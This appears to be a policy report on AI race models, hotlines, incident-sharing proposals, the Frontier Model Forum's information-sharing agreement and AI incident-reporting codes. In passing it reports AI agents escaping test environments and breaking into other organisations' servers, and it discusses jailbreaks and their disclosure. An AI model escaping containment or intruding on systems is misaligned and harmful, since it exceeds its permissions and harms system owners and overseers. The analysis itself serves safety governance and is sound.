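In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

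Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. It has no reason to do so as long as

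s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ / e

The left side is the runner-up's highest expected payoff from overtaking, and the right side is its expected payoff if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ / e, up to the maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. At e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.9 runs a 10% risk of disaster, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 runs an 80% risk.

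If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams gamble. A gambler wins only when all the teams are weak, and for large μ that happens less often than a close race. If teams don't know even their own capability, none of them can tell whether it needs to gamble. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

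| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and μ is small, as in the fourth row. In the other rows, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but developers that constantly test their own models can't return to it.

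These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams cannot bargain over their safety levels, and whatever they know about one another is true. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the model, secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach agreements.

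Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the state's lead in performance, which is again capability minus safety:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one from 2013.

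Public knowledge now has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners won't help, but states that discover they are close cut corners to win. In an example with high enmity that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher. They expect m to be low in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and high near the end, when everyone can see which steps remain. Nobody can measure m for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect quick progress probably believe it is high. If the same is true of companies, developers who predict rapid advances are closer to the case in which openness about capability is dangerous.

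The model's historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". American officers believed their country was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In 1957, by contrast, the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its capability by launching the satellite Sputnik, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right. Khrushchev's claim was also false, and no version of the model includes false claims. His boast is a reason to want evidence with any message about capability.

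In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and the overall risk rises. This version fits AI developers better, since a company's agents can break into someone's servers even if the company isn't leading the race.

### News of accidents and news of progress

In both models, "information" means knowledge of capability. News of an accident can instead give a competitor a reason to be more cautious. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test through a flaw in widely used software, and the developer tells a competitor. The competitor can repair the same flaw, and it learns that a certain shortcut is more dangerous than it had thought. If the developer instead announces that it has finished training a much stronger AI system, the competitor learns how close the race is, which in both models can lead it to cut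 corners.

Developers already make a similar distinction when they share research. Shoker and colleagues point out that commercial labs are often willing to publish work on safety tests but limit access to work that improves performance.

The two kinds of news overlap. An account of how an agent escaped also shows how skilled the agent is, and a notice that a developer has halted training reveals to competitors that its lead may shrink. A sensible accident notice would include what the recipient needs to limit the damage, such as the time, the systems affected, the network addresses and the flaw the agent used. It could leave out the model's size, training methods and test scores.

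News of progress may still be useful as part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager modelled a pact in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes prevent a race, but it must be negotiated and requires far more than a hotline.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting the 1972 naval agreement into an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It would cover military systems that make some decisions without a human, especially in the air and at sea.

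If a drone fires on another country's forces, that country has to decide whether the drone's government intended the attack. Governments can have the same doubt about soldiers, but a soldier ordered to defend a territorial claim can understand that the order doesn't mean starting a war, whereas a drone follows its programming even when the result no longer makes sense. If the drone has lost contact with its operators, they also can't recall it.

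Drawing on the naval agreement, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states accept rules for how their machines behave in encounters, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and settle questions between their militaries. States might also add a hotline for incidents in progress. Horowitz and Scharre also drew on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack and how he had to treat their crews. Captains at sea were out of reach of their governments for long periods, so the rules had to be settled before they sailed.

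Rules about a drone's outward behaviour are easier to check than rules about its software, because other states can watch what it does but can't read its code. CNAS also suggested marking machines with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, though this would help only if governments had good reason to mark them truthfully. A government could also act alone by declaring that its drones will fire only if fired on first.

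The report acknowledges that earlier agreements did not always work. In the First World War, submarines could not obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so states broke the rules. Incidents between the United States and China continued after their agreements of 1998 and 2014. Horowitz and Scharre were even more doubtful about computer networks, because the major powers did not clearly share an interest in restraint there and had not agreed on basic definitions.

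An AI developer's agent raises the same doubt about intention as the drone, but outward behaviour is harder to observe on a network than at sea, because a server's owner may find only partial traces, weeks later. A developer could have its agents identify themselves with a mark in their network traffic, but this would not solve the problem, because an agent that escapes from a test might not keep the mark and a criminal could copy it.

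The idea led to more research. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and a workshop with experts from AI companies, governments and militaries. One participant believed people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) narrowed the subject to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after November 2024, still listed an incidents agreement as something states could adopt.

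### The workshop of OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

The workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team held with the Berkeley lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings, dated August 2023, list 23 authors, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley and four policy research organisations. Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face thus wrote together about misperception nearly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Robert Trager, a co-author of the 2023 race model, was one of the 23. None of them gave a government or a Chinese institution as an employer, though some participants chose to remain anonymous.

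The participants proposed six measures.

| Measure | What it involves | A limit the participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct links between competing states | The other side may refuse to answer |
| Incident sharing | Reports of accidents and near misses | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents on a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders can't easily check them, and rivals may exaggerate or understate |
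| Content provenance and watermarks | Records or hidden marks showing that AI made a text or picture | Users can remove or forge some marks |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Shared tests of models and rehearsals of a crisis | Hard to organise where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Shared tests, and examples of requests that models should refuse | Laws restrict some weapons information, and refusals cover only known dangers |

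The proceedings use the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, to show why states might need a hotline to establish who or what had acted. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the aircraft as military and later corrected itself, but the crew stayed with the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian but kept quiet because he trusted the system more than his own judgment. People on the scene could not easily separate the system's mistake from the crew's, and a foreign government would have found it harder.

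The participants also wanted hotlines for clarifying red lines, the acts that a state says it will not tolerate, before anyone crosses one. This requires talking when there is no crisis, which the line between Washington and Moscow was never meant for.

The participants recognized that a communication line might not be enough. Its users may need a shared view of which AI risks are serious, and each has to believe that talking makes escalation less likely. A government that considers a certain failure trivial has no reason to take a call about it. With three major military powers, one might also exploit crisis communication between the other two. The participants hoped that joint exercises and incident sharing would provide evidence for a shared view of the risks, and they called for research into how policymakers in different countries see those risks.

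Incident sharing had more precedents, including in aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Public databases of AI incidents already existed but mostly collected press reports. Participants suggested a similar database for incidents that affect international security, with attention to unusual weaknesses and model behaviour that developers had not expected. In the simplest arrangement, companies whose staff already knew one another could meet informally to share incidents. A larger system would need an organisation to collect reports from many parties, perhaps modelled on the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks.

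Workshop participants distinguished new and dangerous abilities, such as manipulating users, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign, but did not decide which events of either kind would count as incidents under this design. They were also unsure why anyone would take part. Some suggested rewarding states that accept monitoring with access to testing facilities and shared data, but the United States and China already have plenty of data and so have less to gain. States with weaker technology might also fear that the measures would put them at a disadvantage.

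Participants also did not settle how a recipient could trust a report without seeing trade secrets or users' private data. They listed methods from other industries, including anonymised data, non-disclosure agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. A third party needs money and enough staff to check the reports it receives. Participants considered new offices inside existing government agencies as well as new international bodies. Two groups independently called the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency potentially problematic.

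The proceedings leave out cyber risks because, according to a footnote, legal scholars, NATO and a United Nations group of experts were already working on rules for states in cyberspace, and the subject deserved its own forum. That division of labour was reasonable in 2023, but it meant the workshop did not consider an agent breaking into another organisation's servers, which is what happened in the incidents of 2026. The existing rules for cyberspace were also about what states do to one another, whereas the agents in those incidents belonged to companies.

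### Governments as the people in the room

Many governments at the United Nations supported confidence-building measures for AI, but they agreed on little of the content. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how governments with opposing aims supported such measures in talks on autonomous weapons. Pakistan and others insisted that the measures must not replace a binding treaty. Others considered them worthwhile in themselves, and the United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not serve the same purpose. This support doesn't show that the governments would accept the same hotline, and Puscas found no advanced multilateral discussion of what the measures should contain or who should take part.

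Her study covers international security in general, including civilian uses of AI. It sought states' reactions to a list of possible measures through a closed workshop and a survey. Microsoft helped fund the institute's AI work, but the consultation was with states. She argues that participants in any arrangement have to develop its procedures together, because the joint work helps create trust.

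She also cites a precedent for dealing with differences in terminology. In 2013 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recognised that without agreed terms they might misunderstand one another about computer networks. They decided that states could voluntarily exchange lists of their own terms, with a common glossary as a later goal. AI developers and governments could start the same way, by telling one another what each means by "incident" or "contained".

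In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report different information to their governments, to one another and to independent experts. The group included academics, policy analysts and researchers at Google DeepMind, which is itself a developer.

Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as the design of a model in training, the computing power it uses and how it is trained. Governments, other developers and the experts would all receive accounts of accidents and near misses, test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. Near misses matter because the best-known public database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only harms that had already happened. A developer would get other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give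 companies a reason to join.

In effect, competitors would receive reports of accidents, while reports of progress would go only to governments. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a new way of controlling a model can be both a safeguard and an improvement. Reports of dangerous abilities are a bigger difficulty. Developers who learn that a rival's model can plan over long periods or attack computer systems are warned of a risk, but they also learn how far the rival has advanced. By the reasoning of the race models, this could make close competitors hurry. A developer could send the full evidence to a government agency and give competitors only a general warning and the relevant safeguards.

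The arrangement also depends on the government that receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues want agencies that can keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay impartial. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to build this capacity, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own fields.

### A training run that looks like a bid for dominance

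In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat communication as a matter of deterrence. They expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival lasting dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate and to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable uses of AI.

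In such a world, a rival can see a large data centre from space but not what is running inside it. If it mistakes a commercial training run for a bid for military dominance, it may attack before the run is finished. When a training run fails, or a developer's own agent accidentally damages its systems, the developer's government may also suspect foreign sabotage and retaliate.

A hotline could help with both mistakes, but the first is hard to correct because a state can't show that a run is harmless without revealing something about what the model will be able to do. If the rival is close behind, that knowledge may encourage it to race. A bare assurance reveals less but is easier to fake. The state would also depend on the company for its facts. Participants in the 2023 workshop had already warned that diplomats may struggle to reassure other countries if they don't know what companies at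 home have built.

### Which proposals let developers speak for themselves

| Proposal | Who communicates with whom | Place of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (CNAS) | Militaries with one another | Behind their governments |
| Hotlines (Shoker and colleagues) | Competing states with one another | Behind their governments |
| Incident sharing (Shoker and colleagues) | Companies with one another, or through a shared organisation | A line of their own |
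| UNIDIR study (Puscas) | Mainly states; other participants undecided | Undecided |
| Responsible reporting (Kolt and colleagues) | Developers with governments, experts and one another | A line of their own |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States with one another | Behind their governments |

Most of the proposed channels for urgent messages would connect governments, including an AI hotline between the United States and China, an idea that dates from 2024. According to the proceedings of the 2023 workshop, either companies or governments could carry out its measures, but the hotlines they describe are for states. The channels proposed for developers are mainly for reports, which people write after an event and read without urgency. A company that discovered at night that its agents were inside a foreign computer system would have to find the right official in its own country, explain what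 had happened and wait for that official to call abroad.

The owner of the affected system has an even smaller role. Kolt and colleagues name governments, developers and independent experts as the recipients. Under such a scheme, the operator of the breached Australian health portal would have had to wait for its government to pass on the news.

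## The developers' own information-sharing agreement, 2023 to 2026

In 2024, when Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report to one another, some of the largest developers were already working out their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements.

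For about a year, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. It also tried a simpler kind of sharing. Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI was publishing reports on people who misused its models. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about this work, which put few secrets at risk because it was being made public anyway.

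The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, reported that every member had signed the agreement. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in testimony to a committee of the US Congress (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). His wording suggests that the agreement is separate from the terms of membership, and "voluntary" means that a signatory can still keep a finding to itself.

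### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who the attackers are, how they work or what technical traces they leave.
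- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. Examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and acting autonomously.

A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
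|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Close known safety gaps, for instance by training on synthetic examples |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including automated benchmarks and red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
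| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

The list does not allow a company to use a rival's report to build a more capable product or to time a launch. This limit is hard to enforce because a company cannot easily check what a competitor does with a file after receiving it, and the recipient cannot forget what it has learned. The brief mentions no audit. A warning about a dangerous capability also shows rivals how far the sender has advanced, as in the scheme of Kolt and colleagues.

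The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it has published little about how they work. The members' lawyers evidently still had doubts a year after the signing, because in June 2026 Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition law and under export controls, which restrict the transfer of some technology abroad.

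### How a jailbreak would travel

Suppose a safety team at one member company finds a prompt that gets the company's model to write malware, and suspects the prompt also works on other companies' models. The Forum's published accounts describe some of what would happen next, and the rest is inference.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The finder checks that the item is in scope | Jailbreaks are a named example of a vulnerability | Safety staff and lawyers decide together |
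| The finder decides whether to share it | Sharing is voluntary | A company is more willing once it has repaired its own model |
| The finder sends it | The channel is confidential and protects intellectual property | Staff first take out details of the model's design |
| Other members receive it | Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks | All five get it at about the same time |
| Recipients test it and repair their models | Testing and better safeguards are permitted uses, and the Forum reports improvements at member companies | This particular jailbreak leads to a repair |
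| Recipients tell the finder what happened | Nothing | Some do, since the same teams deal with one another repeatedly |

Sharing a jailbreak could be valuable even if the exact prompt fails on the recipient's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

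An outside researcher who finds the same prompt has no published way to submit it to this channel and must approach each developer separately. Barton-Cooper, who has done so, and Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for developers, describe problems with this. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but only from accepted researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the agreement does not clearly allow them to warn a second company. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A Forum member that receives an outsider's finding could pass it on to the other members, but nothing the Forum has published requires it to.

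Recipients also have to judge how urgent a jailbreak is. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, a flaw that one developer puts in its top category may barely interest another. Governments have the same difficulty. In 2026 an alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft severity scale to give developers and governments common terms for describing jailbreaks.

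The draft scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If attackers gain nothing new, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

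In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws, and lists measures similar to Anthropic's. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. If members adopt it, a sender could tell recipients how serious a jailbreak is in shared terms. It would not help with an agent that breaks into a server without being tricked by a user.

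### Members and absentees

The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers outside it include xAI (now part of SpaceX) and all the Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute. xAI is not a member and may not have wanted to join. A poor safety grade does not keep a company out, since Meta is a member and received a D+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite. xAI received a D−, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+.

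The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced a plan to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this, and in June Meserole still counted six members. No seventh signatory seems to have been announced by December 2026.

xAI's parent company did join a different group. On 27 July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 founding members, among them SpaceX, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list. Microsoft is the only company in both groups. The alliance builds open-source security tools and aims to repair and disclose vulnerabilities, which is useful to a company under attack but does not tell it whose agent is on its servers.

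The Forum's 2023 mandate included governments, but in May 2026 the Forum was still only exploring how to share information with them. Many developers each have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models. Meserole said companies also need to know when an agency might have to make public what they tell it in confidence.

He also told Congress that the hacking skills of the latest models had followed a trend visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers had been relatively unaware of it. If so, six companies had been free to discuss capabilities of concern with one another for more than a year, while the officials who had to react to those capabilities did not anticipate them.

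### Evidence that members use it

Almost everything known about how the agreement has been used comes from the Forum. In February 2026 it reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used the agreement to produce sets of test questions and guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. In May it added that the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

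These claims are plausible, since all six companies face similar jailbreaks and benefit from fixing them. But they are impossible to check, because the Forum did not give the number of items shared, a breakdown by company, the time from discovery to notice or the number of fixes. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but publishing totals would give attackers little help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and the extent of its use to be public.

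The best independent evidence concerns attempts to copy models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models, and some let outsiders do it for products that won't compete with theirs. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone extracts answers at scale in violation of the teacher's terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three American companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts and identify who was behind them. OpenAI confirmed it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

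There is a safety argument for this exchange. Meserole told Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse such a model if its maker releases it openly. The commercial motive is at least as clear, because US officials reportedly put the profit lost to unauthorised distillation at billions of dollars a year. A company that warns its rivals about a copier gives away little and may get useful warnings back, so its willingness to do this is weak evidence that it would tell them about an embarrassing accident of its own. Even on distillation, according to the Hindustan Times, members shared only a limited amount because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

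Warnings about copying can also be mistaken, because heavy traffic from many accounts may come from a large customer running tests rather than from someone copying a model. If one developer makes this mistake and tells five others, the customer may lose access to several models at once, and it cannot dispute the accusation in a channel it does not belong to.

### Accidents outside its scope

The agreement's definition of a threat covers only attacks on models, so it excludes an agent that breaks into another organisation's servers. The developer might still report the event as a capability of concern, since "model autonomy" is one of the examples, or report the flaw that let the agent out of its test environment as a vulnerability. Either report would go to the other members, who could repair the same flaw in their own systems. The organisation with the agent on its servers would not receive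 the report unless it was one of the six members.

The permitted use called "incident response" allows recipients to prepare plans before an incident, but does not set up a line for use during one. None of the Forum's published descriptions gives a deadline for sending or answering a notice, or mentions a duty officer. Keeping one person on call at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, and the Forum's operating revenue for all its work was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Its members could easily pay for this staffing if they wanted it.

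A non-member such as Hugging Face has no published route into the channel. The Forum's annual report ends with a general e-mail address, similar to the public mailbox to which OpenAI sent its warning to Australia. The agreement also omits pauses in training, since none of its three categories covers a developer's reasons for stopping.

The Forum defends the narrow scope on practical grounds. It argues that sharing works best when the people who build defences get information they can act on, and that a vague mandate would send them too many reports without context and lead companies to stop taking part. Meserole also prefers building on existing channels to creating new ones. Many industries already have groups in which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and on this view an intrusion at Hugging Face is an ordinary computer-security incident that security teams know how to handle.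 The first year gives the case for a narrow scope some support, since six fierce competitors signed the agreement and, by the Forum's account, kept using it. They might never have signed one that also required them to tell one another about their accidents.

Ordinary security channels work well when the victim knows whom to contact or doesn't need to know. Hugging Face could contain the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but only the developer running the agents could explain it, and a group of six developers would have been an obvious place to ask. The Forum warns that information fails to reach those who need it most when nobody is responsible for receiving it. A contact at each member who had to tell any system's owner whether activity on that system came from the member's agents would meet that need without changing the agreement's three categories.

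## Codes of conduct and the agencies that receive developers' reports, 2023 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement connects six companies. A wider group of developers has accepted public codes of conduct, which governments, industry bodies and independent experts wrote between 2023 and 2025. Laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to report serious accidents to public agencies.

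### What the codes require between parties

| Code | Words on contacting others | Who accepted it | Absentees | Language of the text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | 16 companies by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI and all Chinese developers | English | Voluntary |
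| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" | The G7 governments; companies don't sign, but can report on their practices through the OECD | No signature list, so no formal refusals | English, with a Japanese translation | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "to work toward information sharing" | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek, Alibaba | English | Voluntary |
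| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Disclosure of safety practices, but no duty to notify others | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Foreign developers | Chinese | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, July 2025 | "reporting to the AI Office" | 21 companies, plus xAI for this chapter | Meta refused; no Chinese developer signed | English only | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding |

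Most clauses in these codes concern a company's own safety work, nearly all of which it can do without contacting anyone outside. The White House signatories promised to test models before release, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. In Seoul, companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and to publish how they would stay within them. The Chinese commitments cover risk management, testing and the security of data and equipment.

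The clauses on dealings with others are weaker. "Work toward" sets no deadline and names no recipient, so a company that stays silent about an accident hasn't clearly broken its promise. Kolt and colleagues quote two further White House promises, in which companies agree to report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" and to support "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities". The second helps an outsider warn a developer about a flaw in its model, but neither obliges the developer to warn an outsider whose server its agent has entered.

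The White House text had one practical result, the Frontier Model Forum. The text asked companies to create or join a forum for sharing information, and four of the first seven signatories announced the Forum five days later.

The Seoul text is more specific about recipients. Companies should share details they can't publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". If an agent harms an organisation abroad, the developer's own government may hear about it while the victim's government does not. DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, described the Seoul commitments as voluntary and planned to follow them with binding requirements for the few companies building the most powerful systems. The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list a bill to impose them.

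In China, developers' legal duties go further than the industry's promises. According to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades their safety practices, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require "timely" reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Both sets of rules mainly concern content, and the institute notes that the reporting duty is not directly tied to catastrophic events.

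### Signatures on the EU Code

The EU Code has the most detailed reporting rules of the five. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was down to 21 companies and xAI, but it still included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral.

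Fewer companies would report accidents under the Code than have signed it. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers worldwide. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms with no duties under that chapter.

Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". xAI accepted the safety chapter but, TechInformed reported, criticized the rest as "overreach". No Chinese company was on the list of signatories. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the AI Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, including with the Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

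The AI Act is equally authoritative in all the EU's official languages, but the Code exists officially only in English. The Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes AI-generated translations, with a request that readers report mistakes in them. The reporting commitment doesn't specify a language, so a national authority may receive an urgent report in a language its duty staff read slowly.

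### The EU Code's deadlines

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set four deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The deadline depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
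- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

Companies have more time to report a death than a security breach, presumably because an intrusion may still be spreading when the company finds it. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

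Signatories to the Code promise to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents could stay unaware of them for a long time. They also promise to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the company or the authorities. An organisation that finds an unknown agent on its servers could use such a channel, if one exists, but the Code sets no deadline for a reply.

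The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response so far and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can note any missing information and submit its analysis of the cause later. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

These staged reports resemble the ones the US Navy uses for incidents at sea. They address most of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that leave no time for analysis.

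A near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't, has no reporting deadline of its own, but the AI Office may still learn of it through a Model Report. Each signatory keeps a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If a near miss seriously weakens that explanation, the signatory has to revise the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the new version.

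Article 78 of the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send. The Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither provision gives a company immunity if its report shows that the company broke the law.

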